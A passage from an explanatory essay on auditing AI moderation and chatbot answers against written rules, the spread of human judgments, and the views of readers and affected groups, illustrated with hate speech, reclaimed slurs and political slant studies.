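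Outside raters gave mixed support. The 165 crowd workers agreed with the authors less than the models did, although they too disagreed more on the texts that divided the authors. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited five political scientists, specialists in two of the topics. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models were divided. So experts also found these texts hard, and the authors probably didn't split because of inexperience.

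It is less clear how far this applies to hate speech. Most of the 14 concepts were topics like fiscal policy or gun control, which a reader can usually identify in a text without taking a moral position. The three coders also had similar training, and a panel with more varied backgrounds might have disagreed about texts that these three found clear.

### A workflow for improving the rule

Nakamura and colleagues turn their findings into a procedure. Researchers write a codebook, apply it by hand to a small random sample, and revise it wherever they disagree or hesitate. They then look for remaining gaps in the codebook by taking further samples and reading the texts on which the models disagree. They drop any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another. They stop revising when clearer instructions no longer settle the disagreements.

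Some texts will still be ambiguous at that point. Forcing them into one category would raise agreement, but the labels might no longer measure the concept. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are ambiguous and the model labels 180 of the other 900 hateful. The reported share of hateful comments would then be between 18%, if none of the ambiguous comments is hateful, and 28%, if all of them are.

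A researcher estimating how common hate speech is can use a range, but a moderator still has to keep or remove each of the 100 comments. A platform therefore needs a default for comments that remain in doubt, and choosing it means deciding whether leaving up hate speech is worse than removing acceptable comments.

### A hate speech policy and simulated posts

The closest test on hate speech itself is *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (Davidson 2025, Nature Human Behaviour). In a series of conjoint experiments, Davidson gave models simulated social media posts and a hate speech policy, and compared their decisions with those of 1,854 people.

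*AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (Davidson, 2025), a companion paper on the same people and posts, describes the set-up. The posts looked like screenshots from X and varied in the type of slur, swearing, topic, replies, number of likes, and the poster's apparent race and gender, which people could infer from a name and a photograph. Some posters were anonymous. One type of slur was the reclaimed, respelled form of the n-word that many Black Americans use among themselves. Each person read a short policy based on X's own, then chose which post in each of 15 pairs was more likely to violate it.

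The larger, more advanced models came close to people's judgments and took context into account as people did. In an earlier version of the study, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, GPT-4o matched people especially well in recognising that members of a marginalised group may use reclaimed slurs differently from outsiders. This is encouraging for the march comment, although "dyke" was not among the words tested.

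Biases tied to demographic groups and particular words remained common, mostly in smaller models, and some models reacted strongly to the profile pictures. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) also found that cues to a speaker's ethnicity could reverse a model's verdict on hate speech and that larger models were more robust.

The rule determines whether considering the speaker is a bias. A platform that exempts reclaimed slurs needs a model that takes the speaker's identity into account, but the same model would be wrong for a platform that bans the words outright. Davidson found that prompting could increase models' sensitivity to context but not eliminate it. Some models might therefore keep making exceptions that an outright ban doesn't allow.

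The policy in these experiments was one paragraph long. It banned direct attacks on people for their race, sexual orientation and other protected characteristics, but had no clause on reclaimed slurs. Some of the agreement between people and models on those slurs must therefore have come from social norms that both already knew. This is good for anyone who wants models to share people's judgment, but it is weaker evidence that a written rule guided either of them. The task also tested only relative judgments, so a model could rank every pair as people do and still draw the line between "keep" and "remove" in the wrong place.

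The companion paper gives evidence that people and models struggle with the same cases. People took about 4.5 seconds longer to choose when both posts contained the same slur or neither contained one, which is around 40% of the typical decision time. Three reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, also wrote more for these pairs. Davidson suggests that platforms could send cases with unusually long reasoning to human reviewers.

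### Do models follow the rule or their own habits?

A model can match a rule's verdicts most of the time without following the rule. For example, a rule against hostile intent and a rule against practical instructions for causing harm might require the same verdict on 60 of 100 comments and different verdicts on the other 40. A model that flags any comment that sounds nasty, regardless of the rule, could be right about all 60. On each of the other 40, it would be right under one rule and wrong under the other. Its accuracy would then average 80% across the two rules, even though its verdicts never changed with the rule.

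Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested for this failure in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*. They gave four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 7B) the same texts under three separate criteria: offensive wording, the author's harmful intent, and concrete instructions that a reader could follow. They called the ability to change verdicts when the criterion requires it "criterion-conditioned behaviour".

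The models often failed to distinguish between criteria. On a dataset of conversations between users and chatbots, they matched the original labels 90–94% of the time. But where the intent and instruction criteria required different verdicts, they got both right in only 6–17% of cases. On three other datasets the range was 22–53%. For example, Llama labelled the question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" unsafe under both criteria. The question suggests harmful intent but contains no instructions. Under the wording criterion, the models flagged too much, including mild, joking or quoted language. A model that overflags in this way would judge the march comment poorly however carefully the platform worded its exemption.

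To produce the labels behind these figures, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score each text on six features, such as how sensitive its words were and how neutral its author seemed, then converted the scores into labels with fixed cut-offs. Five people with a research background in language technology checked 200 examples. On average, a person matched the derived label 80% of the time on intent and 92% on instructions. If those matches were independent, a person would match both labels about 74% of the time. That figure is only roughly comparable to the models' scores, because the examples came from all four datasets, but the models scored so much lower that faulty labels probably explain only part of the gap.

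This result seems to conflict with that of Nakamura and colleagues, whose models applied codebooks about as well as people did. But Nakamura and colleagues used one concept per study, so a model that could generally recognize a text about taxes could score well without closely following the codebook's details. Zhang and colleagues changed the criterion and kept the text the same, which tests whether the instructions affect the model's verdict. Their criteria were also shorter than a full codebook, and newer models may do better. An auditor can run the same kind of test on a real policy by giving the model each comment twice, once with the exemption for reclaimed slurs and once without it, and checking that the verdict changes only where the exemption applies.

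The wording of a rule may also matter. *Attribute-Based Diagnosis of LLM Alignment With Hate Speech Annotations* (2026) compared ratings from versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with human ratings. The models' ratings closely followed people's on concrete attributes, such as whether a comment insults or humiliates someone, but ran in the opposite direction on respect, sentiment and hate speech itself. Because the reversal was so regular, the models may have misread the rating scales rather than misunderstood the concepts. Still, the result gives rule writers a reason to ask about insults and humiliation before they ask whether a comment is hateful.

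### Why systems disagree about the same sentence

Platforms can also buy or adapt moderation systems that come with their makers' own idea of hate speech. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven of these systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. To make the hostile sentences, they combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase, and sometimes a call to harm the group. They built positive and neutral sentences the same way.

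The systems' scores differed widely. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral's moderation service gave the hostile sentences an average of 0.94 and Google's Perspective API gave them 0.51. For hostile sentences about "woke people", scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.94. Scores also differed for positive sentences that contained a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored those with a racial slur against Black people between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's moderation service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14.

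Part of the spread comes from the systems' different scales. Mistral's service flagged a sentence above a score of about 0.63 and OpenAI's above about 0.40, so equal scores can lead to different verdicts. But supporters of written rules would expect much of the spread, because Fasching and Lelkes gave the models no definition of hate speech in order to learn what each system would do by default. Without a rule, the systems differed on whether hate speech can target a political group and whether a slur is hateful in a friendly sentence, both of which a platform could settle in two lines of policy.

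Another test by Fasching and Lelkes complicates this explanation. They gave four of the models 1,000 sentences with ten different prompts, some with definitions of hate speech. Each model's verdicts barely changed across prompts, with an alpha above 0.9, and the models still disagreed with one another. Each model may have applied its own concept of hate speech regardless of the prompt, or the definitions may have been too similar or too general to change many verdicts. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, a short definition didn't bring human raters into agreement either, so this test doesn't show what a detailed codebook would do.

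Fasching and Lelkes had no human judgments to compare the systems against, so their results can't show which system was closest to human judgment. They have since begun comparing the systems with human perceptions of hate speech, according to the Annenberg School for Communication.

### Who writes the rule

Even a model that followed the rule perfectly would reflect the choices of whoever wrote it. The writer has to decide whether lesbians may use "dyke" about themselves and whether insults to a political group count as hate speech. Raters who would have disagreed about these questions now apply the writer's answer, so their high agreement hides the dispute. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may disregard what minorities believe if marginalised people take no part in drafting it.

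Zhang and colleagues likewise distinguish whether a model applies a criterion from whether anyone should apply it. A site for adults might reasonably allow legal sexual content that a general platform bans, and a model could enforce either policy accurately. An audit against the written rule measures that accuracy, but the policy itself needs a separate justification.

Supporters of written rules can reply that every standard involves such choices, and that a published rule at least lets people see them and object. A lesbian who wants to complain has no rule to challenge if a platform removes the march comment because three of five raters disliked it. If the platform instead applies a clause that bans the word for everyone, she can challenge the clause, and one amendment would change the outcome for every similar comment. Users have won such arguments. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears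 appeals against the company's moderation decisions, overturned the removal of an Instagram post that showed homophobic slurs used against Arab LGBTQI+ people. But Tech Policy Press' *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* describes a year of debate over that post, one of more than a million cases submitted to the board.

The reply also assumes that people can read the rule moderators actually use. Röttger and colleagues note that Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages of guidelines, which became public through a whistleblower in 2021. Long guidelines tend to produce agreement, so a platform that publishes only a one-paragraph policy doesn't disclose most of its choices. And if its model doesn't follow the written rule, users could win an argument over the wording and still see the same comments removed. The reply holds only if a platform publishes its full codebook and shows that the model's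 verdicts change when the codebook does.

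## The view that the full range of human judgments should be the standard

Perspectivism is the view that researchers should keep and use differing human judgments instead of merging them into one label. Perspectivists count the two raters who would keep the march comment as part of the answer, whereas under a written rule those raters have either misapplied the rule or run into a gap in it. For a perspectivist, the right description of the comment is that three in five raters find it hateful and two in five don't, so a model that calls it hateful with complete confidence is mistaken.

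One argument for this view is that disagreement among raters is useful information. A comment that all five raters call hateful gets the same majority label as one that only three call hateful, but a platform should expect more appeals over the second. Majority voting also tends to discard the same people's views repeatedly. If lesbians make up 5% of the raters and read "dyke" differently from everyone else, the others will outvote them on almost every comment that uses it, so failing to predict their reading barely affects a model's score.

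Perspectivists also argue that an audit should measure a general-purpose chatbot against people of every opinion, because those are the people it talks to. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to models used as judges. They argue that a reliable judge has to learn the full spread of preferences in a stated population, because a single label treats one answer as true even though the questions are often subjective.

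### From noise to signal

Researchers in language technology often treated such splits as noise and kept a single "gold" label. In 2015 Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty attacked the practice in an article titled "Truth Is a Lie". According to *Seeing the Big through the Small* (2024), they proposed that disagreement is a signal, because labels carry people's interpretations and values. Barbara Plank's 2022 paper called this disagreement human label variation and put the word "problem" in quotation marks in its title. In 2023 Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Valerio Basile called for a "perspectivist turn".

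Part of the appeal was practical. A soft label records how the raters split, such as 60% hateful and 40% not hateful, instead of only the majority's choice. *Seeing the Big through the Small* cites a 2021 finding by Uma and colleagues that soft labels make better training data than majority labels when many good raters have judged each item. Other perspectivists want more than better training data. The title *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) ends with the German word for an end in itself, which suggests that disagreement is worth preserving whether or not it improves a model.

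### OpinionQA and the distance between two spreads

An opinion poll can come close to representing a population, which a handful of raters can't do. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used polls to audit language models. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 American polls by the Pew Research Center, on topics such as guns, privacy and health. Each poll typically had thousands of respondents.

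The auditor gives the model a question with lettered options and records the probability the model assigns to each letter as its next word. The auditor then drops the refusal option and rescales the rest to add up to 100%, which gives the model's spread of answers. This is compared with the spread among all respondents and within each of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. Distributional alignment is how closely the model's spread matches the human one.

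Santurkar and colleagues measure the gap between human and model answers with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving answers further along the scale takes more work, so the order of the options matters. If everyone surveyed answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all", whereas a measure that ignores order would give both models the same score.

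Suppose people answer a question on a five-point scale, and 10, 20, 20, 30 and 20% of them choose options 1 to 5. The model always picks option 4. To turn the human spread into the model's, 10% of the answers have to move three steps, 20% two steps and 20% one step. The 30% at option 4 stay put, and the 20% at option 5 move back one step:

distance = 0.10 × 3 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.20 × 1 = 1.1 steps

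The largest possible distance on this scale is four steps, so the normalised distance is 1.1 / 4 = 0.275, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst. Santurkar and colleagues subtract this from 1, which gives an alignment of 0.725, and average over all questions. Scored against the majority label, the same model counts as correct, although 70% of people chose a different answer.

In the same example, a model that spreads its answers evenly over the five options, as it might if it couldn't interpret the question, has a distance of only 0.075. A low distance on a divisive question is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything about people's opinions. The original results give some reason to worry about this, because OpenAI's ada, one of the smallest and weakest of the nine models, scored highest with every ideological and income group. Most of the other models moved closer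 to a group when instructed to answer as its members would, but ada did not.

None of the nine models matched the American public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public than any model was, and most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. The most heavily tuned model, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates, and it put over 99% on approving of Joe Biden. Comparing only the top answers would have made it look highly representative of Democrats, even though it gave almost no weight to the views of Democrats who disagreed with the most common answer.

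### Other countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, and its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

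Durmus and colleagues also asked the model how someone from a particular country would answer. On average, its answers moved towards those of people in that country, but some became caricatures. When asked to answer as a Russian about sex between unmarried adults, the model chose "morally unacceptable" 74% of the time and "morally acceptable" 0.5%, whereas about 31% of Russians call it unacceptable and 42% acceptable. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the answers closer to those of people in the corresponding countries.

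The scores aren't comparable with OpinionQA's, because Durmus and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options. They also treated each country as one population, so the method can't show whether the model matches, say, rural Turks much worse than urban ones.

Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so their lasting contribution is their method. Later studies have applied the same idea to the kind of content that moderators and graders judge.

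### How well models reproduce disagreement

A model can correctly estimate how much people disagree about a comment but be wrong about which view most of them hold. If 80% of people find a comment hateful and the model estimates 20%, the estimate has the right amount of disagreement but the wrong majority view. Auditors therefore need to test for both the amount of disagreement and the share of people who hold each view.

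Models are fairly good at recognizing contentious items, as the codebook tests by Nakamura and colleagues suggested. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, found further evidence using 220 opinions by US Supreme Court justices. Three law-trained annotators answered 14 questions about each opinion, such as whether it followed the text of a law or its purpose. They could choose either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say". All ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they agreed, and most often when all three gave different answers.

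That result is encouraging, but the study's design partly explains it. With only three options, three different answers mean that one annotator also chose "Unknown/Hard to Say". The models may have been responding to opinions that were unclear to everybody, rather than anticipating that two confident readers would reach opposite conclusions.

Models do much worse at estimating the shares. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested them on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. Some tests used only items on which between a third and a half of people held the minority view. Always answering "half" would be off by at most 17 percentage points on these items. Without example items in the prompt, the models were off by an average of 19 to 29 points, depending on the dataset and the type of model.

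Whether reasoning helped depended on how developers had trained the model. Some reasoning models are trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. On the divisive items, these models came closer to the human shares than comparable ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. Longer reasoning rarely helped them. Ordinary models improved in 70% of comparisons when prompted to reason step by step.

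Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and an ordinary one gave different estimates. In 85% of them, the reasoning model assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary model considered people's different backgrounds. Training on problems with an answer key may have led the reasoning models to treat every question as having one correct answer.

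An auditor can either ask the model what share of people would call a comment hateful, or ask it for a verdict many times and count the answers. In tests by Ni and colleagues, asking for the share gave the better estimate of human opinion more than 90% of the time. Repeated verdicts were better at predicting the majority label, so an auditor who wants to estimate both the share and the majority label should use both methods.

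*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used repeated verdicts, having four models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, label the emotion in each of 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times. The models' answers varied only slightly more on comments that people disagreed about, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.24. A much smaller model trained on human labels for the same kind of comments reached 0.47. Asking the models directly what share of people would choose each emotion might have narrowed the gap.

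The models matched people best on emotions that particular words signal, such as gratitude and love. They matched people poorly on approval and realisation, which readers have to infer from context. The march comment also depends on context, so it is probably one of the harder cases.

Model judges have the same problem, at least before any adjustment. Lyu, Do and Pergola's *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) compared judges with individual human ratings on 14 benchmarks, including one of moral verdicts on people's anecdotes. Its main judge, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, had an average Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.565 from the human ratings, on a scale that runs to about 0.83. Kulmizev and colleagues (2026), cited in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), found that the spread of models' labels only partly matched human disagreement and that the match differed between models.

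Human data closes much of this gap. Lyu and colleagues reduced the distance to 0.377 with a standard correction of the judge's output, and to 0.352 with their own method, which adjusts the model's internal state. Retraining the judge to match the spread of human ratings, as *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) proposed, came closer still but changed far more of the model. All these corrections need items that several people have already rated, an expense many users of model judges hope to avoid.

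### What happens to the minority's labels

If majority labels discard information, models that learn from them should struggle where people disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested this on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on nearly half of the posts in the training set. The test set had 950 disputed posts, and on 405 of them (42.6%) the crowdworkers split between hateful and offensive. That is more than the third expected if disputes were spread evenly across the three possible pairs of labels, but most disputes were still over whether the post was normal.

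Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why crowdworkers disagreed over whether text was hateful or offensive. They highlighted the words behind their labels, and in 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, more than half of the highlighted words were the same. The raters in those pairs were mostly reading the same evidence and drawing the line between hateful and offensive in different places.

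Muhumuza and colleagues then trained a small language model on the majority labels. It was right about 80% of the time on posts where the raters had agreed and 58% of the time on disputed posts. Training on soft labels gave almost the same result. A model with a separate output for each of 106 raters did worse on disputed posts, at 55%.

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the labels are at fault. The drop alone doesn't prove this, because "right" means matching the majority label. Raters match the majority every time when all three agree, but only two-thirds of the time on average when they split two to one. Their own score therefore falls by 33 points, more than the model's. A model that had learned the minority's views perfectly would also lose points whenever it expressed them.

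The confidence scores are better evidence for the perspectivist view. On posts that had split the raters between hateful and offensive, the majority-label model's average confidence when it was wrong was 0.71, compared with about 0.50 for the model with separate outputs. A platform could use that lower confidence to send disputed posts to a person.

Models that predict individual raters also tend to be less accurate for people who often disagree with others. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, trained 15 algorithms on 46 datasets to predict how particular people would rate a text, and found that this effect was modest but consistent. On a 100-point scale, a typical error of 20 points would grow to about 25 for someone whose tendency to disagree was one standard deviation above average.

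The number of ratings a person had given made no significant difference, so collecting more labels from dissenters may not be enough to fix this. Lowmanstone and colleagues left large language models out of the main study because in early trials they cost too much and did no better. Some of the gap is probably unavoidable, since people who vote with the majority are easier to predict, but it is still an awkward result for methods meant to preserve minority views.

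### Prejudice, error and small panels

A population can be prejudiced or misinformed. If 30% of people believe that a vaccine causes infertility when it doesn't, a model that matches them exactly will repeat the falsehood in three answers out of ten. Perspectivists can set such cases aside, because a factual question has a correct answer and isn't contested content in the relevant sense. They can't set prejudice aside for that reason, because if a quarter of a country thinks gay people shouldn't be teachers, that opinion is part of the range of judgments they want the model to match.

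Santurkar and colleagues accept this. They say that matching racist views would be undesirable, and they offer OpinionQA as a probe, not as a benchmark for developers to optimise. This is sensible, but it gives up part of the claim that the full range of judgments should be the standard. If some departures from public opinion are improvements, the auditor needs another standard to identify them. The rest of the claim is still useful, because when a model's answers are consistently far from those of people over 65, the developer should at least know about it and be able to give a reason.

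Small panels are a more technical problem. Suppose 60% of all readers would call the march comment hateful. Exactly three of five randomly chosen raters will call it hateful only 35% of the time, and 32% of the time most of the five will say it isn't. Because the panel is so small, a model that correctly estimates 60% would appear to be wrong by 17 percentage points on average. With 100 raters, a majority would say the comment isn't hateful only about 2% of the time.

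Real data show the same instability. Lyu and colleagues cite a study whose researchers collected 100 judgments per item on whether one sentence follows from another. In two subsets the researchers had selected, the original majority label changed for 25% and 32% of the items. This is a problem for majority labels too, but a bigger one for perspectivists, because they need the share of judgments for each label as well as the majority label. Polls avoid the problem by surveying many people. For hate speech, perspectivists have to pay for larger panels or report results only as averages over many comments.

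### From a spread to a single answer

Even if a model's answers perfectly match the distribution of judgments in a population, that doesn't determine what the model should tell one user. It could give each answer as often as people in the population do, present several views, or adapt to the group the user belongs to.

OpinionQA rewards models for answering in proportion to human opinion. This is useful for predicting survey results but works poorly for moderation. If 60% of readers find the march comment hateful, a proportional model would remove 60 out of 100 identical comments. The totals would reflect public opinion, but chance would decide whose comments were removed.

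Presenting several views treats users more equally. A chatbot asked about abortion can describe the main positions and how many people hold each. Giving a view held by 2% of people as much space as one held by 50% would mislead users. But a multiple-choice test can't give the model credit for such an answer, and Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether their multiple-choice results carry over to ordinary conversation. A model that moderates comments can't use this approach, because it has to either keep or remove each comment.

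Adapting to a group, which researchers call steerability, can help when a user asks how a certain community sees an issue. Santurkar and colleagues warn that it could also create echo chambers and increase polarisation. The caricatured Russian answers show that models can adapt to a stereotype, and even an accurate group average can be wrong about a particular member. For example, a lesbian who hates the word "dyke" would get an answer meant for lesbians who like it. Models may also change their answers in response to hints about who is asking, even when they haven't been told to adapt.

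Perspectivists can reply that the spread of judgments is meant as evidence for whoever makes the decision, not as the answer. A platform might remove insults only if at least 70% of readers find them hateful, but remove possible threats if 30% see a threat. Majority labels set the threshold at 50% for everything, and nobody has to defend that choice. The march comment would stay up under a 70% threshold.

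This reply is convincing where the platform has good estimates of the shares. An error of 20 points, which was typical of the models that Ni and colleagues tested on divisive items, could turn 60% into 80% and lead the platform to remove the comment. The platform also has to decide whose opinions count towards the 70% threshold, and the spread of opinions doesn't determine either that choice or the threshold itself.

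## The view that readers and affected groups should be the judges

Supporters of the third view think the opinions that count are those of a text's readers and the people it is about. They consider an answer about gun control slanted if its readers think it takes a side, and a comment offensive if it offends the people it is about. Slant and offence are partly effects that a text has on people, so readers' reactions are part of what the auditor wants to measure. A linguist could list every insulting pattern in the march comment and still not know whether a lesbian reading it would laugh or feel threatened.

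The people affected also know things that a general sample doesn't. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* compared ratings by members of three groups with scores from Google's Perspective API. Among the posts where the two differed most, one used an anti-gay slur in its British sense of a cigarette. Another contained the n-word in a paraphrase of a song by the rapper Noname. Someone from the community could recognise either use, but the API's scores were based only on the words.

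Perceptions also matter because people act on them even when they are mistaken. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief they held but most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. A three-round conversation lowered agreement by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The drop was 0.86 points, or 28% smaller, among people who had first read a strongly worded message that ChatGPT was biased against their party. A model that its readers consider partisan will therefore be worse at correcting their errors, regardless of what experts think of its answers.

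Some supporters of this view would ask users at large, because a chatbot serves all of them, while others would give extra weight to the people a text affects most. The two approaches are nearly the same for political slant, since almost everyone has a stake in how a popular chatbot describes tax policy. But they can produce opposite verdicts on the march comment, because lesbians would be a small minority of any general sample.

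### Asking users at large

In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published the largest test of the approach that asks users at large. They collected ordinary written answers from 24 models made by eight companies, instead of giving the models political quizzes as other researchers had. Hall points out in Harrison (2025), *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, that people don't use chatbots that way. The questions covered 30 political topics, including school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship, and some were suggested by respondents who were asked what they would want to ask a model.

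Each of 10,007 Americans made 18 assessments comparing answers in pairs, for a total of 180,126. The answers were anonymous, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, so nobody could mark Grok down for being owned by Elon Musk.

Hall describes the scoring in *AI's Political Architecture*. Each rater says whether an answer is slanted and, if so, in which direction, and the researchers average the responses. For example, "slanted left" might count as −1, "not slanted" as 0 and "slanted right" as +1. If 55 of 100 raters see a left slant, 30 see none and 15 see a right slant, the answer scores −0.40.

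One question was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that it should, because execution gives nobody a second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or whether the penalty deters crime, and raters saw it as leaning left. They scored an answer from Google's Gemini as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as leaning right.

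On 18 of the 30 questions, raters thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left, and they thought one widely used model leaned left on 24. Raters perceived the strongest lean in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. The averages for Google and DeepSeek could not be distinguished from neutral.

Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a smaller left lean in the models of seven. The fact that the two parties mostly agreed on the direction is the most persuasive part of the study. If raters had simply been calling anything to their left biased, Democrats should have found many of the answers fair or even conservative.

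An average can still hide disagreement among raters. If half of them find an answer slanted left and half find it slanted right, it scores zero, the same as an answer that everyone finds neutral. The measure is also specific to the United States, because the raters were placing answers on an American political spectrum. An answer on health care that seems left-wing to Americans might seem unremarkable in Denmark.

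The results began to go out of date within months, and the companies have since replaced the models in the study. When the researchers repeated the exercise with the major models available in late summer 2025, all except Gemini still leaned noticeably left. But Grok now had the strongest lean, and Democrats saw a left slant in only three of the five models that Hall reports on. A 2025 ranking is therefore a poor guide to the models people use at the end of 2026.

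Hall told Harrison that surveys of this size cost too much to run regularly, and suggested that companies could survey small groups of users and train a model to predict their reactions. In the 2025 study, however, models poorly predicted whether people would find another model's answer biased. Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless use models as graders in their own tests of political bias.

OpenAI responded to the study by pointing to its efforts at neutrality. According to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, the three researchers replied that they were measuring how users perceive a model's default slant, not what its makers intend. On this view, user perception is the right thing to measure, because a company can sincerely aim for neutrality and fail to achieve it.

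### Asking the model to be neutral

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to take a neutral stance and had people rate the new answers. Raters saw less slant in them and considered them better. Republicans also reported somewhat more interest in using the models in the future.

The neutral answers contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". In its neutral answer on the death penalty, a Google model gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that American states remain divided, which is a real change in content. But readers may also respond to the cautious tone alone. If so, a developer could lower a model's slant score by adding hedges to an answer that still leaves out the victims' families. The auditor can test this by having people rate two versions of an answer that differ only in tone.

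The quality ratings complicate the perspectivist ideal of matching the spread of public opinion. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers that raters had scored as unslanted, above answers that leaned towards their own party. A model that advocated abolishing the death penalty as often as the public does would match public opinion on the issue, yet readers could find each of its answers one-sided. The ratings call for some caution, because a reader who likes an answer may be inclined both to rate it highly and to call it fair, but partisans still did not, on average, give the highest ratings to their own side's answers.

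### Choosing a jury

A general survey gives each rater one vote, which suits political slant better than it suits slurs. To give affected people more weight, the auditor has to decide how much. Gordon, Lam and colleagues devised a method in 2022, in *Jury Learning*, that makes this decision explicit. It works as follows:

1. Collect labels for many comments from a large number of raters, and record facts about the raters such as their gender and race.
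2. Train a model to predict how each individual rater would label a comment, using the text, the rater's earlier labels and the groups the rater belongs to.
3. Specify a jury, for example 12 seats of which some number must go to lesbians.
4. Draw raters from the dataset who fit those seats, and predict how each of them would label the new comment.
5. Combine the 12 predictions into a verdict. Repeat this with other juries drawn to the same specification and take the middle result, so that it doesn't depend on which individuals the computer happened to draw.

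Suppose the model predicts that a third of lesbians and two-thirds of other users would call the march comment hateful. On a jury of three lesbians and nine others, about seven of the 12 jurors would call it hateful, and the platform would remove it. With nine lesbians and three others, about five would, and the comment would stay up. The comment and the predicted opinions are the same in both cases, so the choice of jurors decides the outcome.

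Majority labels usually come from a mix of raters that nobody chose on purpose. Jury learning requires a platform to state the mix, and its users can then object to it. The system can also report which other juries would have reached a different verdict. When Gordon and colleagues had practitioners compose juries, the practitioners chose diverse ones, and 14% of the classifications changed.

However, the jurors' judgments are predictions of what people would say if they read the comment, and Lowmanstone and colleagues found such predictions less accurate for people who often disagree with the majority. Including a lesbian on the jury also does little to represent lesbians if they disagree with one another about the word.

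### How far a community agrees about its own slur

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, published in April 2026, measured such disagreement directly. Its researchers gathered about 12,000 posts containing the f-word, the n-word or the b-word, added examples from existing datasets, and selected 100 texts for each slur. Twenty-one people labelled the texts, with six to nine people per slur. Each belonged to a community that has reclaimed the word they assessed: LGBTQIA+ people for the f-word, Black people for the n-word and women for the b-word.

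The annotators judged whether the use was derogatory, whom it targeted and what kind of reclamation it showed, if any. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the text as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would want that if the author did not. This design matters because the researchers specified the author's identity, which readers of the march comment don't know.

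Agreement was still low. These are the Krippendorff's alphas for three of the questions:

| Slur | Is the use derogatory? | Report it if the author is in the group? | Report it if the author is an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-word | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| B-word | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| N-word | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.06 |

Annotators agreed even less on the kind of reclamation. All the annotators of a text chose the same answer in only 3–7% of cases, and in almost all of those they thought the slur was not reclaimed. They never all agreed that a use expressed pride or that it expressed camaraderie.

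Some of this disagreement comes from missing context. The annotators saw no profile pictures, replies or earlier posts. When one tweet said that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad", one reader took it as a reference to Beyoncé and another thought it made no sense. Others told the researchers that they couldn't imagine some texts as reclaimed, which made the question about types of reclamation hard to answer. But interviews with seven of the annotators suggested that personal history with a word also affected how they read it, and more context wouldn't remove that difference.

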